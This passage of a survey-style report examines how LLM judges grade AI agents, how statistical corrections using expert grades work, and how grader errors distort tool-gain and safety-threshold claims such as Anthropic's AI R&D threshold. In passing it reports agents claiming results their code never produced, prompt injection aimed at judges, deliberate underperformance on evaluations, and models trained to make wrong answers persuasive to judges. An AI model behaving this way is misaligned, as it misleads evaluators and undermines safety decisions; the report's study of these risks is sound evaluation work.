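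*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared five judges of this broader kind with ordinary reasoning judges on three shared tests and found "no uniform agentic advantage". The judges ran on different models, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. The tests use fixed pairs of answers, so they reveal little about grading work whose evidence is in a file or database.

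### What the trace reveals

The simplest problem to look for in a trace is a claim that no tool result supports. *AgentLTL* (2026), which covers agents that answer questions about code, asks a judge whether the tool results support every factual claim in the answer. An answer fails if it names even one function that appears in none of those results. The same test would have caught GPT-4's remark that it could not find a supplier for its nerve agent relative, because it had never searched for one.

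A trace also shows failed calls that the final answer leaves out. Other mistakes look normal even in the trace. For example, an agent may query a working tool about the wrong molecule and get a correct result for that molecule. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested this kind of mistake with general-purpose agents by inserting wrong but valid inputs into their tool calls. The agents then failed about two thirds of the tasks they would otherwise have solved, and they rarely repeated the call with the right value. A judge can catch this by comparing each tool input with the original request.

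However, a number that no tool returned isn't always fabricated. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) gave agents a corrupted calculator for arithmetic problems. Some agents silently used a different value, often the correct one. A rule that every number must come from a tool would fail those answers even when they were correct, and pass an agent that copied the calculator's mistake.

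### What else comes with the trace

Traces are long, and judges may handle them badly. *BabelJudge* (2026) lists three biases to test for: preferring the longer trace, overlooking calls to tools that do not exist, and overlooking wrong inputs. Such calls and inputs are errors that an evaluator would hope to catch by showing the judge the trace.

Extracting the relevant evidence first can greatly help the judge. In *EVIDENT* (2026), a study of agents that operate graphical interfaces, judges agreed with people 89–97% of the time when given extracted evidence, compared with 58–72% when given the raw screenshots. The extractor can still leave out something the judge needs.

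A judge can also be persuaded that an agent succeeded because its record looks purposeful. In a control experiment in *AgentHorizon* (2026), one judge saw traces of computer tasks without the instructions. It marked 98.9% of them as successful, whether or not they matched the instructions the experimenters had paired them with. The mismatches were subtle, so the figure does not apply to agents that crash or get stuck. But it does show that a convincing trace is weak evidence of success unless the judge checks it against the task.

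The trace may also reveal which system is being graded through its tools and typical behaviour, which undoes blinding. For phone agents, *iOSWorld* (2026) reports that a Gemini judge agreed with people slightly better than a judge from the agent's own model family did, but the comparison used only 32 runs, too few to show favouritism. A more direct danger is text in the trace that instructs the judge to give a high grade. You, Cai and colleagues list such prompt injection among the risks of judges that can use search engines and databases.

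### Evidence from scientific agents

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match to a scientific grading task. Eight combinations of model and agent software each attempted 100 research tasks from seven scientific fields. The 800 runs averaged about 92 steps. Some agents claimed results that their code had not produced, or described methods that their logs showed they had never run.

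Three experts labelled the failures in 50 of the runs. For comparison, Claude Opus 5 read each transcript in a single call. An agentic judge received the code, logs, data and reports, could run code, and followed a rubric that required a file name, log line or exact value for every fault.

| Measure | Single call on the transcript | Agentic judge |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa with experts, 45 specific failures | 0.53 | 0.75 |
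| Kappa with experts, root causes | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Share of the experts' specific failures found | 63.5% | 80.7% |
| Share of reported specific failures that experts confirmed | 70.2% | 85.4% |

This is good evidence for the combined changes, but it can't separate the effect of running code from that of the extra files or the stricter rubric. The experts had also refined their categories on the same 50 runs, so agreement on new runs could be lower.

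In physics, *Reimagining computational quantum research with AI scientists* (2026) uses a similar judge to grade attempts to reproduce published figures. The judge traces the plotted values back to the saved data and code, then compares the results with prescribed checkpoints. It treats an unsupported number as a critical fault, but not a curve in the wrong colour.

Even a full trace can't show that an answer depended on the data. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) deleted from a dataset the gene that identifies endothelial cells, which line blood vessels. They then asked an agent which gene identified those cells in the dataset. The agent noted that PECAM1 was missing but still answered PECAM1, as "the only option left", and the benchmark gave it full credit.

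Zhang and Li argue that no judge can solve this by reading one run, because two agents could produce the same trace and answer but respond differently if the data changed. They therefore ran agents on edited datasets, some with the evidence removed and others with it reversed. They counted an answer as evidence-grounded only if the agent answered correctly on the original data, changed or qualified its answer when the evidence was removed, and followed the evidence when it was reversed.

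On 18 questions about single-cell biology, Claude agents were right 95% of the time with the data and 83% without it. Only 41% of their answers were evidence-grounded. When researchers hid the gene names on ten tasks, the share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%, which suggests that the agents had sometimes relied on remembered biology instead of the data. Using prior knowledge, such as the fact that PECAM1 is a marker of endothelial cells, isn't a fault in itself, but it matters if the score is supposed to measure data analysis.

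### When the judge's own check fails

None of these experiments gave judge and agent the same faulty tool, so they can't show how often a shared fault leads a judge to confirm the agent's mistake. A judge that repeated a logged call would discover if the agent had misquoted the result, but a tool with a consistent fault would return the same wrong result again.

The programming results from Findeis and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that tools independent of the agent can correct a judge's mistakes. Judges without tools picked the correct solution in only 26–42% of pairs, and otherwise preferred failing code written by GPT-4. A preference for familiar text may explain this, since most of the judges were GPT-4 models. Running the code largely overcame the problem, because whether a program works does not depend on its style. Judge and agent can also safely share an atom counter, but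 not a neural network that predicts reactions.

A judge with tools can still choose the wrong check. Findeis and colleagues inspected 30 of their system's failures and found that it had picked the wrong tool in 9. In 18, the judge was wrong both with and without tools. Xu and colleagues found that training helps where code can settle the question. Evaluators can also prescribe the checks, as the quantum physics study does. Or they can require precise evidence for every fault, as Fei and colleagues do, so that an expert can see what the judge checked.

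Software cannot check some claims. A program can confirm the numbers behind a new finding but not that the finding matters. Even with full access to the files, Fei and colleagues were less confident in labels about an agent's depth of thought than in labels about code that contradicts a report. A judge with tools must still rely on its own reading for claims that software cannot check, and it should mark them as unchecked in its report so that an expert can grade them.

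## Correcting a judge's scores with a small set of expert grades

Even a judge with tools makes mistakes, and an evaluator with thousands of answers can't pay experts to find them all. But the evaluator can still correct the overall score. Experts grade a sample of the answers, and the evaluator uses the differences between their grades and the judge's to adjust the score for the full set.

### Two error rates

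The false accept rate, a, is the share of wrong answers that the judge passes. The false reject rate, r, is the share of correct answers that it fails. If p is the true share of correct answers, the judge passes 1 − r of those and a of the rest:

observed pass rate = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a

Solving for p gives

p = (observed − a) / (1 − r − a)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect medical test. It requires r + a to be below 1. A judge that passes 60% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones has r = 0.4 and a = 0.6, so the formula divides by zero, and the judge's grades contain no information about which answers are correct.

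The two kinds of mistake partly cancel, and the true pass rate determines which has the larger effect. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the example of a judge with a = 0.3 and r = 0.1. This judge overrates systems with a true pass rate below 75% and underrates those above it. It also makes systems look more alike, scoring true pass rates of 20% and 90% as 42% and 84%.

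Grading more answers with the same judge doesn't correct the judge's bias. It narrows the 95% confidence interval (a range calculated so that it would contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies), but the interval is still centred on the wrong number. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true value, except at a few pass rates where the judge's mistakes happened to cancel out.

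### How a judge can reverse a ranking

In this example with invented numbers, a model answers 40% of a set of chemistry questions correctly without tools and 70% with them. The judge often passes fluent wrong answers and sometimes fails terse correct ones, as EvaluatorGPT seems to have done.

| | Unaided | Tool-grounded |
|---|---|---|
| True pass rate (p) | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| False accept rate (a) | 0.60 | 0.15 |
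| False reject rate (r) | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Observed pass rate | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Corrected with each system's own error rates | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Corrected with averaged error rates | 0.77 | 0.41 |

The observed rates are 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.74 without tools and 0.70 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.15 = 0.57 with tools, so a true gain of 30 points from tools appears as a loss of 17 points.

When the correction uses the judge's error rates on each system separately, it recovers the true scores: (0.74 − 0.60) / 0.35 = 0.40 and (0.57 − 0.15) / 0.60 = 0.70. To save money, an evaluator might estimate one pair of error rates for the judge and use it for both systems. The averages are a = 0.375 and r = 0.15, which give corrected scores of about 0.77 and 0.41. The ranking is still wrong, and the false gap has doubled to 36 points.

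No other shared pair of rates would correct the ranking, provided r + a is below 1. A shared correction subtracts the same number from both scores and divides both by the same number, which widens the gap between them without changing their order. Experts therefore have to grade a sample of answers from every system in the comparison.

The same thing happens with real models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Google's Gemma 3 12B with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark whose answer key gives the true scores. On biology, Gemma scored 4.8 points higher than Qwen, but the judge, Mistral Large, placed it 12.7 points lower. A correction that used the same judge error rates for both models widened that gap to 33.0 points, with an interval of 19.4 to 49.3, so someone who saw only the corrected result would have been very confident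 that Qwen was better.

The size of 1 − r − a, known as Youden's J, is a useful warning sign. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. In biology, Mistral Large's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but 0.09 on Gemma's, and the data could not rule out zero for Gemma. Sharing one correction between models can be misleading even when their J values are similar. On mathematics, the judge's J did not differ clearly between the two models, and their true scores were 0.3 points apart. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

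### Prediction-powered inference

Expert grades can also correct the score without any estimate of a or r. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a small set of trusted measurements with a large set of cheap predictions. For a judge, the estimate is

judge's average over all answers + average of (expert grade − judge's grade) on the expert-graded sample

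Suppose the judge passes 57% of 5,000 tool-grounded answers. Experts grade a random 100 of these answers and pass 75, while the judge passed 61 of the same 100. The corrected estimate of the pass rate is 0.57 + (0.75 − 0.61) = 0.71. The expert grades alone would give 0.75, but the judge passed a higher percentage of this sample than of the full set, which suggests that good answers were overrepresented in the sample.

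The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus

1.96 × √(σ²_d / n + σ²_j / N)

Here σ²_d is the variance of the differences between expert and judge, n is the number of answers that experts graded, σ²_j is the variance of the judge's grades, and N is the number of answers that only the judge graded. Judge grades are cheap, so N can be large enough to make the second term negligible. The width then depends on how much the difference between expert and judge varies. A judge that marks every answer exactly one point too high on a ten-point scale adds nothing to the width, because the difference is constant.

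Angelopoulos and colleagues make no assumption about how accurate the predictions are, but their basic method assumes that the expert-graded answers are a random sample of the same population as the rest, and that nobody used those grades to build the judge. An evaluator who rewrites the judge's prompt until the judge matches the experts on 100 answers needs a fresh sample of expert grades to estimate the judge's bias. The formula is older than language models, and survey statisticians call it the difference estimator.

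A bad judge can make this estimate less precise than the expert grades alone, because the differences may vary more than the experts' grades do. *PPI++* (2023) solves this with a weight, λ:

expert average on the sample + λ × (judge's average over all answers − judge's average on the sample)

With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. The best λ depends on how well the judge's grades correlate with the experts'. With the invented error rates for tool-grounded answers, it is about 0.51, so the estimate above becomes 0.75 + 0.51 × (0.57 − 0.61), or about 0.73.

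### How much precision each method gives

The table continues the invented example, with 200 randomly chosen expert grades for each system and unlimited judge grades. It shows the approximate 95% margin of error in percentage points.

| Method | Unaided (true rate 40%) | Tool-grounded (true rate 70%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correction with own error rates | ±16.0 | ±9.5 |
| Expert grades only, no judge | ±6.8 | ±6.4 |
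| Prediction-powered inference | ±7.1 | ±6.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weight | ±6.2 | ±5.3 |

The error-rate correction is by far the least precise method. It divides by 1 − r − a, which is only 0.35 for the unaided answers, so any error in the estimates of a and r nearly triples. It also uses the expert grades only to estimate the judge's error rates, although they are direct evidence of how many answers are correct. The best method is only slightly more precise than using the expert grades alone.

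Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the error-rate correction in large samples, and their simulations agree. In Fiedler's biology comparison, error rates estimated separately for each model gave an interval from −63.5 to +52.8 points, which is too wide to be useful. The weighted method put Gemma 14.9 points ahead, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7. Gemma was ahead, but the estimate was three times its true lead of 4.8 points, which lies outside the interval. The method is right on average over many random samples, so one unlucky split of the questions might explain the miss. Fiedler advises doubting every estimate when the judge is this poor on Gemma's answers.

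Lee and colleagues prefer the error-rate correction for a different reason. Experts often grade one set of answers in advance, and the evaluator then applies the results to later sets with a different share of correct answers. Suppose experts had graded tool-grounded answers to easy questions, 90% of them correct. The judge would have passed 69% of those, so the average difference between the expert and judge scores is 21 points. Adding that to the judge's 57% pass rate on the real test gives 78%, 8 points too high. The error-rate correction still gives 70%, because a and r haven't changed.

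But that last condition may well fail. Harder questions usually lower the share of correct answers, and they may also raise the judge's error rates, since judges do worse on questions they can't answer themselves. With expert grades on a new random sample from the real test, there is no need to assume that either the share of correct answers or the judge's error rates have stayed the same.

The error-rate correction also needs an accurate judge to beat simply averaging the expert grades. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge that makes both kinds of mistake equally often must be right more than 85% of the time, even in the best case, when the system's true pass rate is 50%. They tested seven judges on human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers, and none was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among those that came closer. On AlpacaEval,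 which is easier for judges, even the small GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

The number of expert grades needed depends partly on how accurate the system is. Lee and colleagues give a case where about 200 grades produce an interval less than 10 points wide. The judge in that case has a = 0.3 and passes 30% of the answers, so the corrected score is zero, and the interval is narrower because it can't extend below zero. With the same judge and a system that is right half the time, their formula gives an interval about 18 points wide for 200 grades, and narrowing it to 10 points would take about 640.

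### Why a judge rarely saves more than half the expert grades

With unlimited judge grades and the best weight, n expert grades are worth as much as

n / (1 − ρ²)

expert grades without a judge. Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's grades and the experts' grades, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always match. If half the answers are correct and the judge makes both kinds of mistake equally often, ρ is twice the agreement rate minus 1. A judge that agrees with experts 80% of the time then has ρ = 0.6.

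| Agreement on balanced data | ρ | Expert grades are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.4 | 1.19 times as much |
| 80% | 0.6 | 1.56 times as much |
| 90% | 0.8 | 2.78 times as much |
| 95% | 0.9 | 5.26 times as much |

A judge that agrees with experts 80% of the time raises the effective number of expert grades only from 200 to about 312. GPT-5.2 fell short of that rate in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), agreeing with human preferences between chatbot answers 68.34% of the time. Under the same conditions, that would multiply the effective number of grades by about 1.16. Preferences are partly a matter of taste, though, so a judge may agree with experts more often on whether a molecule is the right one.

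A judge that is no better than the system it grades cannot produce the larger factors in the table. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove this for pass-or-fail grades when the judge agrees with the true grade at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated system is right. In that case ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge's scores can at most double the effective number of expert grades, however many answers the judge grades.

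For example, suppose a system answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge grades 90 of those 100 answers correctly. At best, the judge fails all 10 wrong answers and also 10 correct ones, so half of its failing grades are mistakes. The factor is then 1.8. If the judge instead passes five wrong answers and fails five correct ones, the factor is only 1.25. As the system improves, if the judge's error rate stays equal to the system's, the best-case factor approaches 2 without reaching it.

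Dorner and colleagues also prove that, for pass-or-fail grades on randomly chosen answers, no unbiased method (one that is right on average) is more precise than prediction-powered inference with the best weight.

This matters most for new models, because the available judges are usually older and may be weaker. A new chemistry agent with good tools could easily be right more often than a judge without them. A first expert grade cost $86 in GDPval, so at that rate 200 grades for each of two systems would cost about $34,000. If the theorem applies to the judge, using the judge could at best halve that cost.

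Actual savings were usually smaller. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Dorner and colleagues used several 2024 models as judges, and the best possible factor stayed below 2 except when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 compared chatbot answers, the factor was always below 2. These models are old, but improving both the judge and the system doesn't remove the limit, because the theorem depends only on how the two compare.

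A judge that reports a probability instead of a pass or fail does somewhat better. Reporting probabilities helped Llama 3.1 405B on MMLU, but the factor stayed below 2 when Llama graded the stronger Claude 3.5. Dorner and colleagues proved a similar limit for judges that report probabilities under the weighted method. They also showed that the limit rises when the judge makes fewer mistakes than the system it grades, so a judge that makes half as many could reach a factor of 4.

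The theorem is therefore less of an obstacle when grading is much easier than answering. In *Beyond Case Law*, the judge had the official answers, and its grades were right more often than the GPT-4o answers it was grading. The factor, calculated from the published error rates, is about 2.3. A judge that can count atoms or rerun code may have a similar advantage over an agent that must plan the synthesis, but it has no comparable check for deciding whether a new finding is important.

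A judge can reach high agreement by chance and save no expert work. For the system that is right 90% of the time, a judge that marks a random tenth of the answers as wrong agrees with the true grade on 82% of them, and its average score is exactly right. High agreement also doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. At 90% agreement, the judge's score can be 10 points too high for one system and 10 too low for another, so it could rank systems less than 20 points apart in the wrong order.

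### Choosing which answers experts grade

Having experts grade only suspicious answers, such as those the judge failed, can bias the corrected score. In the invented example, the judge fails 43% of the tool-grounded answers, and about 41% of those are actually correct. An evaluator who treated the failed answers as a random sample of all answers would add 41 percentage points to the observed pass rate of 57% and report 98% instead of 70%. The experts would also never see a wrong answer that the judge had passed.

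Uneven sampling is fine if the evaluator sets each answer's chance of selection in advance and adjusts for it. If experts grade half of the failed answers and a tenth of the passed ones, each failed answer in the sample counts as two and each passed one as ten. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which introduces the GLIDE software library, describes several such designs, including one that sends experts more of the answers for which the judge's score is uncertain and another that accounts for the relative cost of expert and judge grades.

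A third design divides the answers into groups, such as organic synthesis and spectroscopy, and calculates a separate weight for each. This helps if the judge is good at one subject and bad at another. Similarly, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a version of its method that lets error rates differ between groups. Both approaches still need expert grades in every group, and three grades in a group provide almost no information about the judge.

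For the error-rate correction, the balance of correct and wrong answers matters too. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about 10 of each to roughly estimate a and r, then choosing the rest to make the interval as narrow as possible. For example, if the judge accepts few answers and often accepts wrong ones, experts should grade more wrong answers than right ones. This is awkward in practice because nobody knows which answers are wrong until an expert has graded them.

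Evaluators may also want to choose which answers experts grade next after seeing the first grades, perhaps to concentrate on two systems that are nearly tied. Most methods for combining judge and expert grades don't allow this. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) develops one that does, for rankings built from pairwise comparisons.

Adjusting the judge's scores for answer length costs much less than any of this, but it can make the judge less accurate. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), the length of machine-written summaries had a correlation of 0.79 with human quality scores, and correcting for length made the judge worse at finding the best summaries. The adjustment helped on another test, where length was unrelated to quality. A long synthesis plan may be padded, or it may include the quantities and conditions a chemist needs. An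 evaluator needs expert grades to find out which, and those grades could be used to correct the judge directly.

### Reporting the result

Only 16% of over 400 benchmark papers reported even basic statistics, according to a count cited in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026). Researchers who use judges often measure agreement with people on a small sample, describe it as "substantial", and then run significance tests on the judge's raw scores. Arawjo shows how this can mislead even careful researchers. In one demonstration, the researchers combine several judges, set aside data for validation and have two people grade a random subset, but still get a highly significant result that is entirely false.

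More surprisingly, for many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". One possible reason is that when a judge has little random error, a small, consistent bias is easier to mistake for a real effect. Arawjo builds the correction into the test. The accompanying software, evalstats, does this automatically and requires at least 15 expert grades. As a rule of thumb, Arawjo considers a judge worthwhile if ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. In the invented example, ρ² is 0.31 for the tool-grounded answers and 0.15 for the unaided ones, so experts might as well grade alone.

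All of these methods treat the expert's grade as the truth. Lee and colleagues assume that experts either agree or have a fixed procedure for settling disagreements, which is optimistic for a subject where two experts agree only 70% of the time. If a panel of experts shares a blind spot, the corrected score will contain the resulting error, and the confidence interval won't reflect it. When a better standard exists, the same arithmetic can correct the experts' grades. An evaluator could have chemists grade 500 planned reactions, run a random 50 in the laboratory, and use the results to adjust the chemists' average grade.

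Fiedler recommends that reports name the correction method, say whether the systems shared any expert grades, and give the judge's error rates and J with confidence intervals. Reports that compare systems should also give the difference in J between them. A report on the invented example would then show that the judge passed 74% of the unaided answers and 57% of the tool-grounded ones, with false accept rates of 60% and 15%. With 200 expert grades per system and the best weights, the corrected scores are 40% ± 6 and 70% ± 5, a tool gain of 30 points, give or take about 8. Having experts grade both systems' answers to the same questions would probably narrow that margin, because some questions are hard for both.

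## How the grader changes claims about scientific capability

Developers and evaluators use grades to claim, for example, that tools improve a model by 20 points or that a model can't yet do a dangerous kind of research. The grader's mistakes carry over into these claims, often in ways that readers can't see from the final number.

### Tool gain

Tool gain is a difference between two scores, so the judge's errors on both affect it. If the judge has the same false accept rate (a) and false reject rate (r) on both kinds of answer, then

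measured gain = (1 − r − a) × true gain

If r + a is below 1, such a judge makes the gain look smaller but can't change its sign. If the error rates differ between the two kinds of answer, the measured gain can be too small, too large or have the wrong sign. The numbers in these examples are invented.

| True scores, without and with tools | Errors on unaided answers | Errors on tool-grounded answers | Measured scores | Measured gain |
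|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 70% | a = 20%, r = 10% | a = 20%, r = 10% | 48% and 69% | 21 points |
| 40% and 70% | a = 40%, r = 5% | a = 20%, r = 20% | 62% and 62% | 0 points |
| 50% and 50% | a = 20%, r = 10% | a = 50%, r = 10% | 55% and 70% | 15 points |

The judge in the second row is a milder version of the one that reversed the ranking in the previous section, but its errors still hide a 30-point gain. The judge in the third row favors answers that contain database names and decimal places, so it passes half of the wrong tool-grounded answers, and its scores show a gain where none exists.

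The choice of questions also affects the results. ChemToolAgent's gain was positive on some tasks and negative on others even with answer keys as the grader, so two studies that differ in both questions and grader are hard to compare.

### What a low score can mean

Some evaluations try to find the most that a model can do, usually because a developer wants to know whether the model is dangerous. A low score on these evaluations is hard to interpret because the score alone doesn't show whether to fix the model, its tools or the grader. Suppose a model plans the right analysis 80% of the time, its tools then return a correct result 75% of the time, and the grader passes 80% of correct answers and no wrong ones. If these are independent, the measured score is 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.8, or 48%. A perfect model would raise it to 60%, perfect tools to 64% and a perfect grader to 60%.

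Evaluators can separate the causes of failure by changing one part of the evaluation at a time. They can give the model correct tool results and see whether it finishes the task, or ask experts to regrade the failed runs. In the audit of GPT-6 Astra's physics runs, experts regraded the failures and found that some of the work was correct.

Regrading doesn't help if the model held back, because even an expert who correctly grades a deliberately poor answer will give a score that understates the model's capability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes, and might recognise more often that they are being tested.

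How far readers can rule out the grader as an explanation for a result depends on what the developer publishes. OpenAI published figures on how often its automated graders agreed with human graders for PaperBench and GDPval, but gave none when it described the FrontierScience method.

### Two errors at a safety threshold

A safety threshold is a level of capability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. The developer can wrongly conclude that a model is below the threshold, or that it is above it.

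A biased grader can make a model appear to miss a capability threshold it meets, or meet one it misses. Suppose the threshold is a 50% pass rate on a set of research tasks. A model with a true pass rate of 60% scores 47% if a strict judge rejects 25% of correct work and accepts 5% of incorrect work. If a lenient judge rejects 5% of correct work and accepts 40% of incorrect work, a model with a true pass rate of 30% scores about 57%.

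After a missed threshold, the developer may release the model without the safeguards it needs. Nobody can take back stolen model weights or instructions that a user has already copied. A false alarm costs money, delays a release and may deny help to legitimate scientists, but the developer can usually reverse the decision after a better test. If q is the probability that the model is over the threshold, adding safeguards has the lower expected cost when

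q > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act once q exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. The ratio is a judgement, and a lower one is defensible where safeguards would block a lot of useful medical research. But a developer who waits until the threshold has more likely than not been crossed is implicitly treating the two errors as equally bad, which few people would do.

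Experts should first check the answers the judge failed if the claim is that a model lacks a capability, and the answers the judge passed if the claim is that an agent made a discovery.

### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

In 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether its models had crossed a threshold for speeding up AI research. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes this threshold as the point at which AI lets the company make two years of research progress in one. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) By the time its models reach the threshold, Anthropic plans to have made them harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its internal AI development.

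Anthropic's February assessment covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. Most of its tests of autonomous work were saturated, meaning models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to be informative. Its conclusion therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In its first review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion and that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR cited the sample size, the granularity of the questions, the framing, and its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

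The sample size is the easiest of these problems to quantify. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all gave the same answer, up to 17% of their colleagues could disagree (the 95% upper confidence limit). Poor framing may be more serious because it would bias a survey of 1,600 people just as much.

Saturation remains a problem. The November METR update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

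In its August report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached the threshold. METR then spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. Most of the estimates in the table come from Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The estimate from the Opus 5.5 system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and risks) comes from thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

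| Source of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| Anthropic's benchmark index, with unreleased models included | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's overall estimate | About 2 times (1.3 to 3) |
| Informal staff polls on Slack | Up to 12 times |

METR's benchmark figure is higher than Haiku 5.5's because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. A reader with only public results could not have reproduced METR's figure.

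The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* instead describes the 12 from the staff polls as how many times more productive employees thought they were with the best internal model than without AI. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort, and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor. Both numbers could be right. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the total time is 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about half the original.

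The benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on research as a whole. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison. But the index could understate future progress if AI takes over more of the research.

METR also estimated that AI use accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the total speed-up is 2 times, a simple calculation puts the speed-up from AI at 1.8 times, slightly below the threshold as Rodriguez describes it, but the uncertainty is far larger than that difference. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom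 thezvi quotes, went further after reading the organisation's findings, writing that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appears to have been crossed.

This may therefore be a real case of a missed threshold, though nobody has established this. If leaving out needed safeguards is worse than adding unneeded ones, Anthropic would not need to settle whether the speed-up is 1.8 or 2.1 times before adding them.

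Outsiders can't fully check METR's judgement either. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

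### The R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the index's scale, which comes from the research organisation Epoch AI and runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, or "leads", it does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

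Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and had its own models rate the work. The models put 26% of it at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February, and none at AL5. They put more than 90% at AL3 or above.

The headline figure depends heavily on the boundary between AL3 and AL4, because at least 64% of the work was just below it. If the raters had placed a tenth of that work one level higher, the figure would have been about 32%. If a quarter of the work they put at AL4 belonged lower, the correct figure would be about 20%. The line between "close direction" and "supervision" isn't obvious, and two engineers could easily disagree about the same task.

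However, a constant tendency to overrate Claude can't explain the rise. Almost all the work in February was below AL4, so if such work were often wrongly graded as reaching AL4, that month's figure would have been well above 1%. This reasoning depends on the same models, instructions and kinds of records having produced both figures. It is also weaker if more of the work was close to the boundary in August, since borderline work is easier to misgrade.

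Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of standard methods and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. The Decoder's *Language models tend to favor other LLMs* describes evidence for that risk from a study in which language-model judges gave better scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers accounted for real differences in performance. Across more than 130 models, the study also found that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable, so using a judge from another company may not solve the problem. But the study concerned the quality of answers, while the index mostly concerns who did the work, and a Claude rater that overlooks a bug in Claude's code could still be right that Claude wrote it.

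Researchers can partly check who did the work without using a judge. In a study of how people use its coding tool, Claude Code, Anthropic had a model classify work sessions and compared the labels with automatically recorded data. The data showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or changing code. That is an easy category, but a similar check could count how often a person rewrote Claude's work or redirected it during a task. Engineers could then rate a sample blind to test how well the model's AL3 and AL4 ratings match human ones.

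### Training a model on a judge's scores

In an ordinary evaluation, the judge's mistakes are accidental, but a model trained on the judge's scores can learn to exploit them. In a common method, the model writes several answers to the same question, a judge scores them, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The model's score can rise because more of its answers are correct, or because its wrong answers become harder for the judge to catch.

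Suppose 40% of a model's answers are correct, and the judge rejects 5% of correct answers and accepts 20% of wrong ones. The pass rate is then 50%. If training makes the wrong answers more persuasive, so that the judge accepts 60% of them, the pass rate rises to 74% even though still only 40% of the answers are correct. Correcting the new score with the old error rates gives 72%, still far above 40%, so experts need to grade a fresh sample after training to measure the judge's new error rates.

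*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* compares the judge used in training with a second judge as training proceeds. Qwen3-30B was trained to write research plans, which a frozen copy of the model from before training graded against rubrics. The copy was too lenient at first, so the researchers told it to list a plan's weaknesses before scoring. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, also graded plans at intervals, but its grades were not used for training.

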